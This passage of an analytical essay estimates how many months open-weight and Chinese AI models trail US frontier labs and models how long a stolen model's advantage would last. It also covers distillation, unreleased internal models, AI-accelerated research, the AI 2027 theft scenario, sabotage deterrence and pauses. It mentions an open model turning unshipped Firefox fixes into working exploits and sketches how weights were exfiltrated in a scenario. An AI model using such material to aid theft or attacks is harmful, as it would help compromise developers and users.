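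The choice of benchmarks matters even more. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, less than a third of the gap on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong, make up 58 percent of that index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below an OpenAI model seven months older. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind when the questions were public but 8 to 10 months behind when they were private. Developers can tune a model for questions they can see, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

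A third measured gap is in hacking ability. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a gap of 6 to 7 months. A model that far behind can still be useful to attackers. Epoch found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks.

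| Follower | Measure | Date | Gap behind the leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | ECI | October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
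| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Open-weight models | Hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models | Hacking tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

### Why the lag does not reveal its cause

A follower that distils each new American model will trail it by the time it takes to collect the model's answers, train on them and release the result. The lag can be just as long for a follower that uses the same published methods with less compute and never distils.

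A rough calculation shows the problem. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. Suppose that both sides' compute also grows fourfold a year, which is an assumption. The leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, then grows 24-fold a year. A follower with the same methods and one *r*th of the compute trails by

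12 × ln *r* / ln 24 months.

With a tenfold compute disadvantage, the lag is 8.7 months. If distillation cut the follower's need for compute fourfold, in line with Epoch's estimate of a several-fold saving, the disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold and the lag to 3.5 months. On these assumptions, distillation saves the follower about five months, but that figure depends on the assumed growth and on a compute disadvantage that outsiders know only roughly. A follower with a threefold disadvantage and no distillation would trail by 4.1 months, so no one could tell from benchmarks which of the two had used distillation.

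CNAS considers whether the pattern of scores could show the effect of distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could cause this if programming skill is easier to extract, but a company with limited money might also concentrate on programming because customers pay for it. The larger gap in hacking is similarly ambiguous. American companies restrict what their public models will do in that field, which could leave less to distill, but Chinese developers may also have worked on it less.

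CNAS describes a test that would separate the effect of distillation from other causes: training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. The difference in ECI between the two models, divided by the leader's yearly gain, would give the time saved. But CNAS cites a projection that training runs on this scale will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the distilled data is scattered across several American providers' records. Even a perfect result could soon be out of date, because grading a 10-million-token answer may help a student model much more, or much less, than grading a 10,000-token one.

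It would also be hard to keep American models' answers out of the version trained without distilled data. Its base model would have been trained on web pages that contain those answers, and perhaps on the output of other Chinese models that were themselves distilled. Removing only the answers the company collected itself would measure what they added, which could be much less than the total effect of American models on Chinese ones.

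scaling01 tried a cheaper method and looked for a date when Chinese progress sped up unnaturally. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. scaling01 does not consider this good evidence of distillation, because catching up may be easier than leading and because the comparison picks out the fastest-growing Chinese companies. The ECI gap also appears to have widened during 2025, so the acceleration may be specific to the tasks in one index.

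Some American companies with plenty of compute also trail. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, scaling01 found Google's models behind the Chinese ones on the Intelligence Index. Compute alone evidently does not determine a company's position. It is again unclear whether Moonshot did better than Amazon through distillation, skill or greater effort.

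### When followers had no access

If a follower lost access to its teacher while everything else stayed the same, that would be a natural experiment. Some Chinese commentators thought this was happening in the autumn of 2026. For more than two months after Kimi K3, Chinese companies released only small, fast models, while American companies released several flagships. American companies had just strengthened their defences against distillation, and many people took the lull as proof that Chinese developers depended on it. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

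Moonshot's release dates offer little support for either side. Its last four flagships came out on 27 January, 20 April, 16 July and 23 October, at intervals of 83, 87 and 99 days, so there was hardly a lull to explain. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also a strong model. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Intelligence Index. But outsiders don't know how much access Moonshot had lost, and it could still train on answers it had collected earlier. According to 佘, the innovations that Moonshot credits for Kimi K3 include a new optimiser and a more efficient form of attention. These may well be real, but a company can combine such changes with distilled data.

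Mythos Preview is a second case because Chinese companies could not buy access to it. The experiment lasted only two months, because on 9 June Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which has nearly the same ECI. In July, Kimi K3 was still about five points short of Mythos Preview. By 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced and two months earlier than scaling01 had forecast for Moonshot. This suggests fast progress, though the forecast used a different index. By then Moonshot could also have been learning from Fable 5 for more than four months, apart from an interruption in June.

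Older cases show that a follower can get close without distilling. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Several companies also followed o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months, although OpenAI hid the model's reasoning. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. By Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind o1. If OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek is right, R1 is not a clear case of catching up without distilling, but AlphaFold 2 still shows that knowing what is possible can be enough to bring a capable team within months of the leader.

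### Models that are not for sale

All these gaps compare public models, and the leading companies have better ones. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's internal record on 4 December. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which runs higher than Epoch's:

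| Month in 2026 | Model released that month | Its score | Unreleased model | Its score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | August internal model | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | September internal model | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | November internal model | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The difference grew from about 1 point to 7 in three months. Anthropic's internal model in September was already stronger than the one it released in November. OpenAI also has an unreleased model, which has no published ECI.

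From June to November, Anthropic's best public score rose from 169.9 to 179.4, about 1.9 points a month. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap in November equals three and a half months of progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro was roughly level with Fable 5.1 and almost 12 points below the November internal model, a gap Anthropic would need about six months to cover, twice Raschka's figure. The six-month estimate is approximate because it combines two indices, and Moonshot may have unreleased models too.

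Release delays also shorten the backward-looking gap. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing could hide about another month of the gap.

A thief who got into Anthropic's servers could take the November model, but a distiller can query only the models Anthropic sells. A distiller can learn from an internal model only indirectly, when the company has distilled it into a product. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model that Anthropic distilled from Mythos Preview. If companies wait longer to release their best models, distillation will become less useful to a rival and theft more useful.

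The leader can also narrow the gap by slowing down. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about half the gap Raschka measured, and a follower could gain that time without copying anything.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch argued in April 2026 that copying is unlikely to overcome a disadvantage of this size. A method that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, so copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

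A follower with little compute has reason to invent more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced important ones. But the leader can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences. Some methods also work better at a larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique saves 10 percent in a tiny training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A follower with smaller training runs gains less from stealing such a technique than its inventor gains from using it.

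Followers can imitate the leader's methods, but the leader also learns from them. American companies read Chinese papers and hire from other laboratories. Even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would have to train a model with them, and if that took three months, the leader would have advanced further by then.

Epoch thinks distillation helps the follower more than any other factor, but not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage across all abilities. It suspects that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the ratio of American to Chinese compute has too. That ratio may now rise, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export rules limit Chinese purchases and rentals of chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

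### Better methods as the main source of progress

Kaplan, by contrast, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms rather than to compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders usually overestimate these figures. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more.

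Scores for older models support Kaplan. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. Nearly all of that difference came from post-training, including reinforcement learning, which also takes compute. In Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months after xAI's Grok 4, scored slightly higher with perhaps a ninetieth of the training compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. Grok 4 was also probably an inefficient model, so the example exaggerates the typical rate of progress.

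As methods improve, a follower that waits can repeat the leader's work with less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait ln 10 / ln *g* years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates *g* at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, and cites an older estimate of 3 for pre-training alone.

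| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The table assumes that the follower's compute does not grow and that it learns each method as soon as the method exists. The two highest rates depend heavily on a few wasteful models such as Grok 3. Theft of methods would matter most where the follower can't learn them right away because the leader keeps its best ones secret. Anthropic seems to think it has methods worth hiding. When the evaluation group METR reviewed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate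 other developers.

A large state could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 40,000 H200 chips that Grunewald estimates had entered mainland China by November could complete one in about 73 days at 40 percent of their top speed. If Kaplan is right, a state that stole Anthropic's methods might train a model of similar ability on chips it already has, but if Epoch is right, it would soon fall behind again for lack of compute.

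The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and that research produces better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this connection in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where investment in compute drives progress in algorithms. On that view, extra compute helps the leader mainly through the methods it discovers. Stealing those methods would give a follower the results of experiments it lacked the compute to run, but it would need compute of its own to find the next ones.

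Stolen weights would let a follower also skip the training run for one generation of models. A stolen model good enough to do research could then help develop the next generation, though Epoch expects AI research assistants to widen the gap even if the ratio of compute between leader and follower stays the same. A leader with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies of the same model.

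## Scenarios and simple models of a theft

The goal of building a first atomic bomb stays the same as rivals advance. If espionage brought the Soviet test forward by a year or two, that gain lasted, because a bomb of the 1945 design would still have destroyed a city in 1955. Both sides went on to build better weapons, but a state could deter an attack without having the best ones. An AI model's value depends much more on what rivals have. A model that finds software flaws is worth less to an attacker when defenders have used a stronger model to find and fix the same flaws.

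Some uses of AI resemble the bomb in that a model good enough for them stays good enough after a better one comes out. Examples are helping engineers design a missile and sorting through a population's private messages. For these uses, the follower keeps whatever time the theft saved it. When the follower is competing with the leader, however, the gap between them starts to grow again on the day of the theft.

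### How fast the gap returns

Suppose that a follower seven months behind steals the leader's best model and closes the gap to zero. From then on it progresses at a fraction *r* of the leader's pace. After *t* months, the leader has made *t* months of progress and the follower *rt*, so the gap is

(1 − *r*)*t* months.

With *r* = 0.6, the gap is 4.8 months after a year and returns to its original seven months after 17.5 months. Seven months is close to the average gap measured in recent years, but the values of *r* are only illustrative.

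| Follower's pace as a fraction of the leader's | Gap one year after the theft | Time until the seven-month gap returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.2 months | 11.7 months |
| 0.6 | 4.8 months | 17.5 months |
| 0.8 | 2.4 months | 35 months |
| 0.9 | 1.2 months | 70 months |

scaling01 fitted trends of 13.8 points a year for Moonshot and 18.1 for Anthropic. At those rates, *r* would be about 0.76 and the gap would return after 29 months. But Moonshot reached its pace while it was behind and could imitate methods that had already worked for others, and perhaps distil the resulting models. A thief that has caught up has nobody ahead to imitate, so its pace would probably drop.

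If *r* stays constant, one theft leaves the follower permanently seven months better off even though the gap returns, much as with the bomb. Without the theft, the same follower would have started seven months behind and been 14 months behind by the time the thief was back at seven.

A constant *r* below 1 also implies that the gap grows forever, and the measured gaps have not done that. They have stayed fairly steady since 2023, perhaps because following gets easier the further behind a project is. A formula with this property is

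gap = 7 × (1 − e^(−*t*/17.5)) months.

It starts out growing at the same rate as before, 0.4 months per month, but levels off at seven.

| Months after the theft | Gap if *r* stays at 0.6 | The same without a theft | Gap if it levels off at seven | The same without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 17.5 | 7 | 14 | 4.4 | 7 |
| 36 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 6.1 | 7 |

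In the levelling-off case, the thief's benefit fades from 3.5 months after one year to less than one month after three. This case seems the more realistic of the two for a follower that keeps up mainly by learning from the leader, since it would have learned most of what it stole anyway. A follower that is losing ground because it lacks compute is closer to the constant case.

### Stealing again, or distilling

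If the follower steals a new model every *k* months, the gap grows to (1 − *r*)*k* before each theft, then drops to zero. With *r* = 0.6 and one theft a year, the follower is never more than 4.8 months behind and is 2.4 months behind on average. Two thefts a year would halve both figures.

Relying on theft may weaken the thief's own research, as it apparently did in East Germany. If repeated theft lowered *r* from 0.6 to 0.3, the seven-month gap would return 10 months after the last successful theft instead of 17.5.

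Distillation never closes the gap completely, but its benefit continues as long as the follower can send queries. If distillation keeps a follower five months closer to the leader than it would otherwise be, as in the earlier rough calculation for a tenfold compute disadvantage, a single theft helps more at first. In the levelling-off case, though, within half a year the theft's benefit drops below five months. After about a year, the total benefit of distillation, added up month by month, overtakes that of the theft.

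A government that wanted the best possible model at one particular moment, such as a military crisis, would therefore get more from theft than from distillation. But it could use both. Chinese companies probably already owe part of their present position to distillation, and a theft would add to that.

### When the stolen model does research

The analysis so far treats the stolen model as a finished product. Unlike a bomb design, a model that is good at AI research could also help the thief build its successor, which would raise *r*. Evidence from two American companies shows how much models already contribute to building their successors.

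METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 employees. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

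OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second instalment, published in November, reported that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. Agents still need supervision because they cannot finish more than half of these tasks on their own, and OpenAI's researchers continue to set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

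The agents were weakest at writing inference code, which a thief needs first to get the model running well on whatever chips it has. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex inference coding tasks. If the thief has Chinese chips that the model's developer never used, the stolen model may be of limited help in writing the code to run on them.

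### Why researchers speed up more than research

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. AI models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, and methods account for a share *s* of normal progress, then multiplying their pace by *m* changes overall progress by a factor of

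*sm* + (1 − *s*).

Overall progress doubles when *m* equals 1 + 1/*s*, which is 3 if methods account for half of progress and 2.5 if they account for two-thirds.

Finding better methods, in turn, takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

With a fixed amount of compute, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a smaller acceleration and estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

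The close agreement offers limited reassurance, because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and Cotra says the figure could plausibly be well above or below ten. The equal weighting is also an assumption. But the general point holds for any reasonable weighting: thousands of tireless researchers still have to wait for their experiments, and a thief has fewer chips to run them on.

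Researchers also need chips to run the AI they use in their work. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. At the median rate, a thousand researchers would use about $880 million worth of AI a year. A thief would pay only for hardware and electricity, not a seller's profit, and a large state could afford that. But chips that are helping researchers write code cannot run experiments at the same time.

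### When the thief's pace rises and when it falls

Cotra's formula gives a rough value for *r*. If the follower has a fraction *ℓ* of the leader's research labour, counting people and AI together, and a fraction *c* of its experiment compute, then

*r* = √(*ℓc*).

This covers only methods that each side finds for itself. It leaves out growth in training compute and what the follower learns from the leader, so real values of *r* would be higher.

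A follower might have as many researchers as the leader but half the compute. If the leader's AI multiplies its researchers' work by ten and the follower's weaker AI multiplies its researchers' work by four, the follower's labour is 0.4 of the leader's, and *r* is √(0.4 × 0.5), or 0.45. If the follower steals the leader's model and can run enough copies, it gets the same tenfold help, and *r* rises to √(1 × 0.5), or 0.71. Starting from zero, the gap then takes 24 months to return to seven months, compared with 13 at the old pace, so using the stolen model nearly doubles how long the follower benefits from the theft.

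If a thief has a tenth of the leader's compute and as many researchers, *r* is √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32, while people do most of the research. As AI takes over the research, labour comes to depend on how many copies of the model each side can run, and the thief can run only a tenth as many. Its *r* falls to √(0.1 × 0.1), or 0.1, even though both sides use the same model. The seven-month gap then returns in under eight months instead of ten. This is one way to see why Epoch AI expects automated research to widen the gap between companies with much compute and those with little.

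A state could soften this effect by pooling its companies' chips in one project. It could also order the companies to serve fewer customers and use more of the chips for research, which would be harder for a company to choose on its own. But the leader could do the same.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month forecast written as a story, is the best-known scenario that includes a theft. The leading American company is called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up the company's progress in algorithms by 50 percent, and China could gain nearly as much by stealing the model. But the Chinese leaders expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security.

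China waits for Agent-2, which triples the pace, so the extra speed it could gain from a theft rises from 50 to 200 percent. Leaving aside the months of use that China gives up, waiting is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of success by more than three-quarters. Soviet intelligence faced no such choice, because it could take each document as it became available.

The theft happens in February 2027. The intruders use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 percent of the file from each of some 25 servers, and they finish in under two hours. Russia also tries and fails. Its spies get American algorithmic secrets, but the country has no major AI project that could use them.

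By August, DeepCent has tested, deployed and retrained Agent-2, and its AI now speeds up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind instead of six, but it moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20. Cotra's formula gives the same answer, because *r* is 0.5 with half the copies and half the experiments.

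The two-month lead is larger than it sounds, because an accelerating leader makes most of its progress in the most recent months. If OpenBrain's total progress since the theft had grown with the square of time, a rival that had made half as much progress would be only 1.8 months behind after half a year. A short lead can therefore mean a large difference in ability, so its length in months is a poor guide to how much a theft matters.

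*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, explains why the theft succeeds. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at each leading American company could work with its model weights, and that half a percent of those with access to important secrets were leaking them. He took this rate from the Manhattan Project, where he counted roughly five spies among the thousand most important people. This is a weak basis for a forecast, since many of the wartime spies were communists who volunteered to help an ally. Dean also polled professionals at AI security workshops. They largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, though people who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most.

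Dean thinks methods are even harder to protect than weights, because a spy needs to get out perhaps one kilobyte of the most useful information a month, compared with two terabytes for the weights. That is a two-billionfold difference, though he calls it millionfold. In the story, one last spy keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August.

In the story, the White House responds to the theft of Agent-2 by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, which makes it harder for China to steal Agent-3 as well. China still has reason to take the risk again, even though it is only two months behind, because by then two months are worth so much progress. Its leaders consider a second theft in August, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre.

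In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, DeepCent again steals Agent-2, but OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors. DeepCent is over six months behind at the time of the theft. With so small a lead at the top, stealing the best model puts DeepCent ahead of every American company except OpenBrain, at least until they release their next models.

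In July 2025, after publishing *AI 2027*, the forecasters added a year and a half to their median timeline for an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI with human-level general ability, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's estimate is several months ahead of the scenario. Cotra's arithmetic gives roughly the same result. A doubling of overall progress implies that methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and in the scenario OpenBrain reaches three times only in January 2027. But METR's range also includes a company well behind the scenario's schedule.

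The dates matter for a theft mainly because security takes time to build. Dean expects that a company that can already stop criminals and insiders would need about 12 months, with a top-priority government effort, before it could stop the most determined state. If AI systems that can do useful research arrive early, that work won't be finished.

### Sabotage

A country can respond to a rival's lead with sabotage as well as theft, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, is mostly about sabotage. They argue that if a rival came close to overwhelming superiority in AI, any major power would disrupt the rival's training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to discourage countries from racing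 for dominance. They treat stolen weights largely as a proliferation problem, and want weights protected somewhat like fissile material so that terrorists cannot get them.

Their argument is about incentives and does not depend on how many months a theft saves, but sabotage can be added to the gap calculation. If sabotage cuts the leader to 0.5 of its normal pace, a follower moving at 0.6 of that normal pace will gain on it and could catch up without stealing anything. A thief that also sabotages the leader could keep the gap closed for much longer than 17.5 months.

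However, theft makes the proposed deterrent less reliable. Attackers know what to hit while the best model exists only in the leader's data centres, but once a rival has a copy, they have to find every place where it runs. In *AI 2027*, America answers the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI compute to a site with no outside connections.

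Deterrence also requires each side to know how close the other is to a breakthrough. METR had 11 weeks of unusual access to Anthropic and still could not say whether research there had become 10% faster or almost three times as fast. A foreign government with several well-placed spies might make a better estimate, but it might also wrongly conclude that a breakthrough had happened and attack.

### If the leader pauses

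The gap calculation changes a lot if the leader stops, and some people at the leading companies would like to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown, and Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next pre-training run. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the important number is therefore the gap that would result if American companies slowed down, not today's gap.

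With a seven-month lead and a follower at *r* = 0.6, the leader could pause for 7/0.6 months, or almost a year, before the follower drew level. If the follower stole the leader's best model on the first day of the pause, it would draw level immediately and be 3.6 months ahead after six months.

The follower's pace might not stay at 0.6, though. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, people and data, and those that come from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models. If half of the follower's pace came from American sources and the United States cut them all off, *r* would fall to 0.3 and the leader could pause for 23 months. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may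 matter a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

A pause does not automatically cut off these sources. If a company stops training new models but keeps selling its old ones, a follower can keep distilling them until it has little left to learn. Distillation alone would rarely take the follower past the leader, but a follower that caught up with the help of distillation could then move ahead through its own research during the leader's pause.

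A leader might instead keep training but not release its best models, which would make theft more useful to a follower than distillation. Suppose the leader's best internal model is five months ahead of its best public one, and the follower is three months behind the public one. Perfect distillation of the public models could gain the follower at most three months, while stealing the internal model could gain it eight.

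Withheld models also sit on the company's servers for longer before they become obsolete. A pause lengthens this period for the leader's best model, because nothing newer replaces it. If the chance of a successful theft were 2 percent a month, it would be about 21 percent over a year. But a company that has stopped a large training run can close network connections and move staff to security work more easily than one still racing its rivals.

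Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the risk of theft is a reason not to build the most dangerous models yet, because if someone stole an automated researcher better than any human, America would lose its lead just when it wanted to use that lead to work on safety. Harjas cites a July break-in at OpenAI, in which the security startup Hacktron took control of two employee accounts. The break-in is good evidence that outsiders could reach a company's code and messages, and so learn its methods, but weaker evidence that they could steal the weights, which companies guard more closely.

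If Harjas is right about security, the timing of a pause would matter. A company that pauses before training such a model leaves a thief a less capable one to steal. If it trains the model first and then pauses to study it, it has to protect the weights for the whole pause. A thief who got them would have the model without whatever its developers later learned about making it safe.
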